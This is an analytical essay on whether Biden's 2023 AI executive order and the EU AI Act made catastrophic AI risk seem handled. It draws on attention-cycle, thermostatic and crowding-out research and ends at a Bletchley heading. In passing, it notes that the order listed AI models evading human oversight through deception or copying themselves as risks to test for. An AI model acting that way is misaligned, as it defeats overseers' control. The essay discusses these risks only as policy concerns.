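# Did the EU AI Act and Biden's executive order make AI risk seem handled?

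## The claim and the issue-attention cycle

Governments took their first large steps on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) between October 2023 and August 2024. US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The same week, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Over the same months, talk of catastrophic AI risk lost prominence. This is the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm or human extinction through misuse or loss of control.

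The claim is that when governments acted, people concluded that somebody was handling the problem and so turned to other things. The belief that somebody is now dealing with a problem is called perceived resolution, whether or not the belief is true. A strong law and an ineffective one can both produce it.

The weak version of the claim is that the policies gave some people a reason to move on. It would be true if even a handful of editors, donors or legislators dropped the subject because of the policies. The strong version is that the policies were a main cause of the fall in attention. For that to be true, they would have to outweigh everything else that might have drawn people away, including the fading novelty of chatbots, a crowded news year, lobbying by companies and boredom. Nobody appears to have argued either version in print or tested it, so the claim is an interpretation, not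 a finding, based on the policies and the fall in attention happening close together.

A similar, better-known argument from 2023 was that one AI problem was displacing another. That June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and the editors of *Nature* both objected that talk of extinction was getting in the way of regulating the harms AI was already causing. The claim here is instead that policy displaced interest in the problem it addressed.

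### From alarm to policy

The surge of interest took eleven weeks, starting on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of anything stronger for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that AI development should be shut down. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, left Google in early May to warn about the technology's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed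 it.

Biden signed his order five months after that statement, which already gives some reason to doubt the strong form of the claim. If attention was sliding by July, an order signed in October did not start the slide. Hearings and promises of regulation may have begun to reassure people before Biden signed anything, but that is a different claim and harder to check. The spring's alarm also probably helped to bring the policies about. Policies made in response to a surge of alarm will nearly always arrive near or after its peak, and attention falls after a peak whatever governments do.

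An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies on how to use powers they already have. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it without one. The AI Act is legislation, so changing it takes the EU's full lawmaking process.

The executive order and the AI Act both used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and the executive order's of 10²⁶. The threshold is convenient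 for regulators because developers can estimate the computation before training begins, but it covers only the largest models. Someone who hears that the government has regulated AI may feel reassured about many systems that the threshold excludes.

### What fell, and for whom

"People stopped caring about AI risk" can mean at least three things. Attention is how much people search for, report on and discuss a subject. Concern is how worried they say they are in surveys. Salience is how high they rank the subject among the problems facing them or their country.

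The environment in the 1970s shows how an issue can lose salience without people becoming less concerned about it. The Harris polling firm asked Americans to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to do something about. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, traces the answers from 1970 and finds that mentions of "pollution/ecology" fell sharply after that year. It explains that other issues were rising and that people tend to answer such questions with whatever newspapers and television are covering. Because respondents could name only two or three problems, another issue could displace the environment even if they were just as worried about it, so a fall in salience is poor evidence of a fall in concern.

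It also matters whose interest fell, because the public, the press, and policymakers and the funders around them follow different things and might react differently to the same policy. For perceived resolution to explain the drop, people must have heard of the policy, believed that it covered catastrophic risk, and given the subject less time for that reason. Most voters may well never have heard of it. Legislative aides and foundation officers will certainly have heard of it, but they are also better placed to know how little it covers. Press coverage could drop without any reporter thinking that the danger had passed, because a summit with heads of government is more newsworthy than most of the guidance documents published in the year after it.

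### Downs's five stages

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of how public interest in a problem rises and then fades. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than by the time the public took an interest. AI is an odd fit here, since the systems have kept getting more capable throughout. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic series of events makes the public aware of the problem. Downs's example is the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967. The public becomes alarmed but also very confident that society can do something effective quite soon. Downs attributed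 this confidence partly to the pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.

Then people begin to realise that significant progress would take a lot of money. It would also require sacrifices from large groups, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them. Cars, for example, cause much of the smog, but millions of people like having them. This third stage passes almost imperceptibly into the fourth, in which intense public interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and some get bored. Most feel a mixture of these. By this time another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery, and its novelty draws attention. The final, post-problem stage is a "twilight realm" in which interest occasionally returns.

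In none of these five stages does the public lose interest because it thinks the problem is solved. People are confident of a solution in the second stage, when attention is highest, and they lose interest as that confidence fades. Citing Downs to show that the public lost interest because a problem seemed solved therefore gets the psychology nearly backwards. Later scholars of agenda-setting, the study of how issues come to public and official notice, did describe this kind of decline, in which the public believes, rightly or wrongly, that government has solved a problem and so feels free to turn to other issues. But that is a separate cause of decline and needs its own evidence.

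While interest is high, governments may set up new bodies and programmes, and Downs observed that these "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. The US government created the Office of Economic Opportunity early in its War on Poverty, and the office still existed in 1972, when poverty had faded as a public issue. Many of its programmes had done well, though on far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would have required. Partly because these bodies persist, a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort on average than one the public has yet to discover. Downs would therefore have roughly predicted a country with a working AI safety institute and little public talk of AI catastrophe, without assuming that the institute caused the silence.

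Catastrophic AI risk may not belong in the cycle, because Downs did not think that every problem goes through it. He gave three conditions. The people who suffer from the problem are a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population. The suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost the ones it had. AI fits the second condition fairly easily, since many people use it and large companies sell it. It fits the first badly, since extinction would affect everyone. But Downs included that condition because most people do not feel such a problem directly enough to keep paying attention to it, and that is also true of a catastrophe that has not happened.

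Whether AI risk is exciting enough to hold public attention is harder to judge. Human extinction is a highly dramatic subject, but it gave television very little to film once the letters and the resignation were old news. Downs thought excitement mattered a lot because "news is consumed by much of the public as a form of entertainment", a line Gabrielle Simonpoli quotes in a student guide to the cycle for the London School of Economics. When television stopped showing riots every night, interest in the problems behind them fell sharply. An open letter is much less of a spectacle than a riot, so interest in it would probably fade at least as fast.

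### Kingdon on success and failure

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the US government's agenda, comes closer to the claim. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, Kingdon noted that people inside government may feel they have solved a problem and so turn to something else. This is perceived resolution, though among officials rather than voters. But Kingdon thought failure could have much the same effect, because policymakers who keep trying to pass or amend a bill grow tired of it and give the problem lower priority.

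Either outcome is consistent with Kingdon's wider theory. An issue gets serious treatment when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, and Kingdon held that such openings rarely last long. Officials can also deal with only a limited number of issues at once.

This makes it risky to draw quick conclusions from officials' silence about AI. In the United States, both of Kingdon's conditions held at once. The president had acted, and Congress had debated AI through 2023 and 2024 without passing a comprehensive law on it. A senator who stopped raising the subject in mid-2024 might have thought the executive order had dealt with it, or might have given up on passing a bill. Only the senator's own account, or a record of which subjects the senator took up next and why, would show which explanation was right.

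### A count of 2,071 changes

Downs relied on his impressions of one issue and gave no figures. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested whether the pattern held across the whole US federal government. They used the *United States Government Manual*, the official guide to federal bodies, to code every organisational change they could find between March 1933 and July 1982. They counted new organisations, replacements of existing ones, and abolitions without replacement. They found 2,071 changes across fifteen policy areas and a residual category. They measured political interest by these changes rather than by budgets because changing an organisation takes a deliberate act, whereas a budget can grow merely because more people qualify for a benefit.

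Nearly every policy area had one clear peak decade, but the share of activity that fell in that decade varied a good deal. It was 67 percent for the environment, which peaked in the 1970s, and only 29 percent for natural resources. To compare this with public opinion, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Twelve of the policy areas appeared in the answers.

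| Timing relative to the decade of peak public salience | All organisational changes | New organisations only |
|---|---|---|
| Same decade | Economic policy, defence, agriculture, foreign affairs, housing, health, energy | Defence, agriculture, foreign affairs, health, energy |
| Decade after | Commerce, justice, education, environment | Commerce, justice, education, environment |
| Decade before | Social welfare | Economic policy, housing, social welfare |

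In eleven of twelve areas, government was busiest either in the decade when the public cared most or in the next one. The four areas with a lag (commerce, justice, education and the environment) are the most useful for the present question, because public concern had already peaked before the main burst of creating new organisations, so that burst cannot have caused the initial drop.

Peters and Hogwood also tested Downs's prediction that a problem ends the cycle on a higher level than it began. For areas that peaked in the 1940s and 1960s, they report that organisational activity was on average 66 percent greater after the peak decade than before it. Their data do not extend far enough before the 1930s or after the 1970s to test peaks in those decades. An increase is plausible, but there are reasons to be cautious about the figure. They list defence, international affairs, welfare, education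 and transportation as areas with markedly higher activity. They do not list housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, and their figures show about as much housing activity per decade after the peak as before it. They include education, although its total activity was highest in the 1970s. Their "1930s" also covers only seven years, while their "1970s" runs to mid-1982, which biases any before-and-after comparison towards growth.

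Government also made different kinds of changes after a peak. In commerce, replacements of existing bodies rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s, as officials reworked what the New Deal had set up in a hurry. Peters and Hogwood give several reasons for such changes. Sometimes the need has gone, as with some defence bodies after the Second World War. Governments that build a lot in a short time make mistakes and have to correct them. A new administration may also have other priorities. It is therefore not unusual for a new agency to get a different name or mission within a few years, and this need not mean that the original problem has gone away.

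These findings carry over to AI only to a limited extent. Peters and Hogwood worked in decades, which is one reason they called the link with public opinion tentative. Everything from GPT-4 to the AI Act's entry into force fits into seventeen months, which would be a single point in their data. They also counted what government did, so the 66 percent doesn't measure how much the public went on thinking about a subject. They also noticed that Downs never made clear whether the public recognizes the cost of solving a problem before or after government responds. If government responds first, the early enthusiasm has already produced agencies and programmes that will remain when interest fades.

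Even so, the two accounts describe the same usual sequence, in which alarm rises, government builds something, alarm subsides, and what government built stays. AI policy in 2023 and 2024 followed that sequence closely, but because the sequence is common, it is weak evidence that the policies caused the decline in alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention falls after a burst of new institutions in 80 percent of cases where the institutions have no effect on it, and in 95 percent of cases where they reduce it. Observing the fall would then multiply the odds that the institutions reduced attention by 95/80, or about 1.2, which would move someone who started at even odds to 54 percent.

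Better evidence would come from cases where the causal claim and the ordinary cycle predict different things, such as when attention began to fall and whether it revived after governments withdrew the policies. Surveys could also help by showing whether people who knew about the policies lost more interest than people who didn't. The causal claim also needs a mechanism that Downs does not supply. Political scientists have studied two candidates: the thermostatic response, in which the public wants less additional policy once it sees policy move in the direction it wanted, and crowding out, in which a weak measure reduces support for a stronger one.

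## How government action can lower the demand for more of it

Besides the thermostatic response and crowding out, government action can reduce the demand for more of it in at least two other ways. A visible act may calm people whether or not it works, or the problem may pass to specialists who work on it with little outside attention. Any of the four would reduce the pressure on a government, but only the calming effect requires anyone to feel safer.

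### The public as a thermostat

The thermostatic model comes from the political scientist Christopher Wlezien. A thermostat calls for heat while the room is colder than its setting and stops once the room has warmed up. The public, as Wlezien argued in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), calls for more policy while it has less than it would like:

R = P* − P

The demand for more policy (R) is the level the public would prefer (P*) minus the level it has (P). Suppose, on an invented scale, that the public would like 60 units of AI regulation and has 20, so its demand for more is 40. If the government raises the level to 30, demand falls to 30, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much regulation there should be and people may be just as worried as before. If something frightening happens in the same month and pushes the preferred level to 75, demand rises to 45 despite the new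 policy.

Wlezien tested the model on US federal spending from 1977 to 1991. Annual surveys asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. Wlezien measured net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little". Surveys can't directly measure the public's preferred level of spending, so for defence Wlezien used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in.

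For every 1 percent that Congress added to defence appropriations, after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points. A ten-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union, the measure of perceived threat, raised that support by 6.6 points the same year and by another 6 the next. A 1 percent rise in total appropriations for cities, education, the environment, health and welfare lowered net support for more social spending by only 0.18 points. When Wlezien tested these five programmes separately, he found a reliable response only for welfare, and the estimate for the environment was practically zero. He also found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

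Two details of the defence result matter for AI. People reacted to appropriations, which are decisions to spend, and showed no separate reaction to the spending that followed. By analogy, a law on AI could lower demand when it passed, before any of its duties applied. The effect also wears off. In Wlezien's model, net support for more defence spending would rise by about 11.5 points a year if appropriations stayed the same. A one-off increase of 10 percent would lower net support by 27 points, and the yearly rise would reverse that drop in less than two and a half years.

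The thermostatic model describes how much more policy people want, not how much they think or read about a subject. The AI policies could have lowered demand for further regulation without changing how much attention people paid to the subject.

### Who notices a policy

This can happen only if people learn that policy has changed. In *The Clues in the News*, Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2016) examined whether newspapers provide that information. They collected almost 53,000 articles on defence from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1980 and 2015, about 40 percent of which mentioned spending. For each year, they subtracted the number of sentences that pointed to a decrease in spending from the number that pointed to an increase. The result correlated at 0.68 with the actual change in appropriations. They then gave 37 of the articles to online workers with no special training,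 who could mostly tell which way spending was going when the article was clear. The workers did worse with articles that had only one such sentence or a mixture of both kinds.

Defence is an easy case because it is always in the news and its budget goes up or down. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien reported that the chain from policy to media coverage to public opinion held for defence, welfare and health but not for education or the environment. AI regulation has no budget figure that journalists can report as rising or falling, so it probably resembles the environment more than defence.

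A policy that few people notice will hardly change the share of the public who want more regulation. Suppose a new AI policy lowers that share by 10 points among those who notice it and has no effect on anyone else. If a fifth of the public notices, the overall share falls by 2 points. The margin of error is about 3 points on a poll of 1,000 people and about 4.4 points on the difference between two such polls. A pollster would need roughly 4,800 respondents before the policy and another 4,800 after it to reduce the margin on the difference to 2 points.

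Flat polls can't rule out an effect on people who were following the news, but an effect too small to show up in polls could not be the main cause of a large fall in public interest. Comparing people who knew of the policy with people who didn't is more likely to detect an effect, because the expected gap is 10 points instead of 2. However, people who follow AI policy also differ from everyone else in many other ways.

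People can react to the direction of policy without following policy itself. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that most Americans know which party holds the White House and know that Democrats generally want government to do more and Republicans less. From this, people infer which way policy is moving, and they react against it. This shortcut fails on issues where the parties don't regularly take opposite sides. For example, opinion on NASA funding does not respond when the other party takes the White House.

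If the parties had no settled positions on AI in 2023, only people who had heard of the policies could have reacted to them. If the parties have taken sides since, demand for AI regulation would tend to rise under a Republican president whatever that president did about AI. An increase in 2025 would therefore not show that people had noticed the withdrawal of any particular policy.

### Reassurance

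The political scientist Murray Edelman thought that people often respond to the display of government action without knowing much about what the action does. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (Edelman, 1960) sets out the conditions under which people stay quiet while government makes policy on regulating business. Edelman wrote of quiescence instead of apathy because an observer can see that a group isn't protesting but can't see its state of mind.

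Edelman's *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) gives the fullest account of how this works. In this account, many people are frightened by a threat they cannot deal with on their own. The government then passes a law or sets up an agency and publicises it. Because people are anxious and the facts are too complicated for them to judge easily what the measure would achieve, they are "eager for reassurance that they are being protected" and assume that it does what it is supposed to do. Public pressure eases, while the regulated companies, which understand the details, go on bargaining over them.

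One of Edelman's examples is the state commissions that supervise gas and electricity prices. Customers would be furious if a private company raised its rates every year or two as it pleased, but few protest when a commission approves the same increases. In another example, pollution law, Edelman thought the new statutes on air and water gave people worried about ecological catastrophe a sense of victory, though it was far from clear that there was the money or the will to enforce them against influential polluters. Officials don't have to deceive anyone for this to happen, since they like to be reassured too, and Edelman thought the most powerful symbols came from people who believed in them.

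Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), a blog post by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes a related claim from Edelman's 1964 book, that the provisions of a regulatory law that matter least get the most publicity. Kling applied it to the new US agency for consumer finance and predicted that banks would extract more from the public with Elizabeth Warren, a well-known reformer, in place than they had before. One of his readers asked why, then, the banks were fighting Warren. That is a fair question for any theory of symbolic policy, because companies have little reason to spend money opposing a rule that costs them nothing. Heavy lobbying against a measure is therefore some evidence that it has substance, though lobbyists can misjudge a bill or feign opposition.

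Edelman also thought that reassurance works less well on people who experience a problem directly, because they go by what they see. Black residents of American cities, for instance, judged progress towards racial equality by their daily lives rather than by news of civil rights laws. Similarly, an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator will not feel better because a government has opened an AI safety institute. But nobody has experienced human extinction, and hardly anyone can check whether a test of a new model has made it less likely. On Edelman's account, people should therefore be unusually easy to reassure about catastrophic AI risk.

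Edelman's argument is weakest in its evidence. He offered cases, mostly of people not protesting, but people also keep quiet because they are resigned, busy or unaware that anything has happened. The closest the 1973 paper comes to a measurement is a remark that presidents become more popular after dramatic actions, even disastrous ones such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. But people can approve of a president without believing that a problem is under control. More recently, *Symbolic Policy*, a short book on Covid-19 in Europe and the 2015 terrorist attacks in France, describes how leaders use symbols in emergencies to foster reassurance and solidarity, and how their choices vary with timing.

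The decline in public concern about the environment after 1970 allows a rough check. Cahn, a professor of public policy, reports in *Smart Growth* that 41 percent of Harris poll respondents volunteered environmental degradation as a major problem in 1970, the year of the Clean Air Act. That fell to 13 percent in 1972 and 6 percent in 1975. Cahn blames the energy crises and inflation for weakening support for environmental laws later in the decade. But most of the drop in the Harris figures came before the oil embargo of October 1973, so the energy crises and inflation can't explain it.

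Cahn also reports that in 1973, 61 percent of Americans said the country was spending too little on improving the environment, and 7 percent said too much. People who believed the new laws had dealt with pollution would probably not have answered that way. The environment had lost salience, which seems to fit Edelman's argument, but most people still wanted the government to do more about it.

### Crowding out

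Most research on whether a weak measure reduces support for a strong one concerns climate change. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on the question. The strong measure was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The weak one was a nudge, which steers people towards a choice without removing the others. Under it, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

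In the first three experiments, participants read about both measures and then imagined themselves as policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so choosing the nudge did not require giving up the tax. The later experiments varied the order, with some people deciding on the tax before they had heard of the nudge and others deciding on the nudge first. Some versions replaced the climate measures with two on retirement saving, using an expansion of social security as the strong measure and automatic enrolment in a workplace pension as the nudge.

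| Experiment | People compared | Support for the strong measure, alone or asked first | Support with the nudge on offer or asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B: carbon tax, costs played down | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 1B: carbon tax, costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 2: carbon tax with the energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 2: carbon tax with a pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
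| 3A: carbon tax | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 3A: social security | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| 3B: carbon tax, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| 3B: social security, policy-school alumni | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| 4: carbon tax | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Pooling the climate results gave a standardised effect of 0.30 (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which is modest by the usual conventions. Some individual comparisons, including both versions of experiment 1B, were not statistically significant. Experiment 2 is the most informative, because a nudge about pensions did not change support for a carbon tax. This means people gave up on the tax because they had another way to deal with the same problem, rather than because they were tired of approving things. Deciding on the tax first did not lower support for the nudge.

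Expertise in policy did little to prevent crowding out. The alumni in experiment 3B had trained in public policy, and more than half said they had held jobs that influenced it, yet their support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points. They also mistakenly rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax at cutting emissions. If AI policy works the same way, legislative aides and foundation officers may be as prone to crowding out as voters.

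In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. When they told participants that the nudge would make only a small difference to total emissions, support for the tax recovered from 60 to 72 percent. Telling them that revenue from the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes raised it to 73 percent. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. This evidence suggests that a government would lose much less support for later measures if it presented a modest one as a first step rather than as the solution.

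*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews studies of how taking up a small green habit affects people's support for climate policy. Support can fall, but the effect is often small, and sometimes support rises instead. Asking people to save energy for the sake of the environment can raise their support for environmental policy, while asking them to save energy to save money can lower it. People who see a small action as a step towards a larger goal tend to go on to do more.

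Experiment 2 seems to conflict with Raimi's conclusion that a small action is less likely to crowd out a policy that resembles it, because the related nudge was the one that crowded out support. This may be because most of the studies behind Raimi's advice on similarity concern one personal habit leading to another. Someone who has bought efficient light bulbs, for example, may come to think of themselves as a person who saves energy. The participants in the six experiments were choosing between ways for a government to solve a problem, so a cheap remedy competed with an expensive one. Passing an AI law is closer to that kind of choice than to a personal habit.

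Voluntary measures by companies can also lower demand for government action. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2017), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. An AI safety pledge could plausibly have the same effect if most leading developers signed it, but probably not if prominent developers were missing.

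All these experiments measured hypothetical choices, usually minutes after people had read about the options. They don't show how long the effect lasts or whether existing laws have it. Participants in the climate studies were also shown a specific stronger measure and its price. Most people have no such measure in mind for AI, so an AI policy may have little support to crowd out.

### The handover to specialists

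Interest can also fall without anyone changing their opinion. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied why American policies stay much the same for decades and then change abruptly. In their account of the quiet periods, as Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a wave of public enthusiasm leads government to adopt a solution. The people most involved then describe the problem as largely solved, with only implementation left to settle. The remaining work is dull or technical, so outsiders lose interest or lack the expertise to take part. Senior politicians leave the policy to a small circle of officials and interest groups who agree on what the problem is.

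Civil nuclear power in the United States is an example. After the Second World War the government promoted it as a source of cheap electricity, jobs and independence from imported oil. Once policy moved to implementation, the public, the press and politicians lost interest, and industry experts, federal agencies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, and a few congressional committees handled the details. From the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety and pressed them at public hearings on reactor licences. More congressional committees took an interest, and during the 1970s negative articles began to outnumber positive ones. By the time opinion turned, the programme was too far advanced to reverse easily.

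The parallel with AI is only partial. Nuclear power began with enthusiasm for the technology, and the specialists who took it over were largely its promoters, whereas AI policy in 2023 began with alarm, and the new safety institutes were there to test the technology. A handover to specialists is also hard to distinguish from the ordinary drop in coverage after a policy is announced. And specialists do not always keep a subject to themselves. Campaigners who fail to persuade one agency can try a court, a legislature or a state government, and journalists look for new angles on old stories.

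### What to look for in AI

If pressure on governments fell after mid-2023, any of the four mechanisms could explain it, and so could boredom. Telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, such as what people who knew of the policies believed, what opponents of stronger laws said, and how busy the specialists were.

| Mechanism | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
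|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic response | People who knew of the policies became less likely to want additional regulation, even if they stayed just as worried. Their demand rose again after governments withdrew the policies. | Demand for more regulation held steady or grew among people who knew of the policies, or fell just as much among people who had never heard of them. |
| Symbolic reassurance | People who heard about a summit or a law came to believe that the danger was under control, including dangers that the measure did not address. | People who knew of the measures went on saying that government was doing too little and remained as worried as before. |
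| Crowding out | Legislators and donors gave the existing measures as a reason not to back stronger ones, and reminding survey respondents of those measures lowered support for a strict law. | Advocates used the existing measures as a foundation for stricter bills, and the reminder made no difference or raised support. |
| Handover to specialists | General news coverage fell while consultations, technical standards and testing increased. | Specialist work dwindled along with the coverage, or public argument stayed just as loud during implementation. |

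## The executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes, 2023 to 2024

A policy can ease worry about catastrophic AI risk only if people think it covers that risk. Biden's Executive Order 14110 named such risks explicitly, including AI help with biological weapons and models that evade human control through deception. But the order gave the government far less power over AI companies than Biden described at the signing.

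### What the order required

Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies, on subjects from visas to patents. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contained the main duties for AI developers. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

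The term meant a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, could be used in many fields, and was good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human oversight through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

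These companies had to tell the government what models they were training or planned to train, who held the finished models' weights (their learned parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

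Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that speed a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Real training runs get well under half of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

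Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence and lets the government demand information from companies. When Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it therefore had to justify the rule as serving national defence. It argued that the defence industry would need these models, so the government had to know how many companies were building them and how reliable the models were. The government could use the information to decide whether to stimulate the development of such models, which the spring's open letters had not asked for.

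Section 4.2 did not allow the government to block a model's release. If a company's own tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to report the result, but the order did not prevent it from releasing the model.

At the signing ceremony, Biden described a much stronger order than the one he signed. According to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he promised to make companies prove "that their most powerful systems are safe before allowing them to be used" and "share rigorous independent test results". The order required neither. Companies had to share the results of relevant tests, but the tests did not have to be independent, and no company needed permission to release anything.

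Biden also claimed that the order was the most significant action any government had ever taken to make AI safe and trustworthy. A few minutes later he added that "we still need Congress to act". The specific laws he then asked for would have limited the personal data that technology companies collect and banned advertising aimed at children. None of them concerned dangerous models. A careful listener could have concluded that the order had taken care of everything except privacy.

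The part dealing with catastrophic risk needed Congress at least as much. Only a new law could have created a general licence for training or releasing large models, or made developers pay for the harm their models caused. The order could not provide money either, so it directed the Department of Energy to build testing tools as far as "available appropriations" allowed. The president does not direct independent regulators, so Biden could only encourage them to consider new rules.

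### How much the agencies carried out

Agencies did what the order told them to do, and mostly on time. The table shows some of the tasks closest to catastrophic risk.

| Task | Due | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports on the largest models and clusters | 28 January 2024 | Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January. It proposed quarterly reports in September but had not made the rule final. |
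| Propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | 28 January 2024 | Commerce had proposed the rule but not made it final. |
| Assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure | 28 January 2024 | Nine agencies had sent assessments to the Department of Homeland Security. |
| Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 27 April 2024 | The White House science office had finished it. Suppliers could choose whether to follow it, but from 2025 researchers with federal funding were to buy only from those that did. |
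| Write guidance on safe development and red-team tests | 26 July 2024 | NIST and the US safety institute had published guidance, which developers were free to ignore. |
| Build tools to test models for nuclear, biological and other threats | 26 July 2024 | The Department of Energy had used its tools to test models for nuclear risks. |

The White House presented each deadline as an achievement. In January 2024, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days and had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report. In July, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) covered the 270-day tasks and announced that Apple had joined 15 other companies in making voluntary commitments.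 In October, *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had finished all of the first year's more than one hundred tasks on schedule. This fact sheet said the order had directed "the boldest actions ever taken to protect Americans" from AI's safety and security risks.

The record of completion appears to be accurate. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked 13 requirements due by March 2024 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that agencies had fully met all of them. Those requirements covered how agencies manage AI and hire people who understand it, so the audit doesn't show whether agencies carried out the safety provisions. Completing a task could also have little effect on AI companies. Commerce, for example, met its deadline on cloud computing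 by proposing a rule, which was not binding. In Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said agencies had spent the year drawing up "guidelines, memos, and reports".

By October 2024, according to the White House, companies had notified the Commerce Department of red-team results, large computing clusters, and plans to train powerful models. The department kept these reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which companies filed them or which models they covered.

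Probably few of the reports concerned a finished model above the main threshold. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who estimated that no model had yet taken 10²⁶ operations to train, though GPT-4 had come close. In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted in the Federal Register that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, estimates that the first model to pass it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order.

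At least one model did exceed the lower threshold for biological data. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold. The Commerce Department planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

A threshold that few models reach can still be reasonable if it is meant to catch the next generation. In *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters put the chance that the government would find a model above 10²⁶ operations before 2026 at 90 percent. Metaculus cancelled the question on 20 January 2025, the day the order was revoked. For most of the time it was in force, the order's best-known safety rule applied to future models and to hardly any that the public was using.

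### Bletchley

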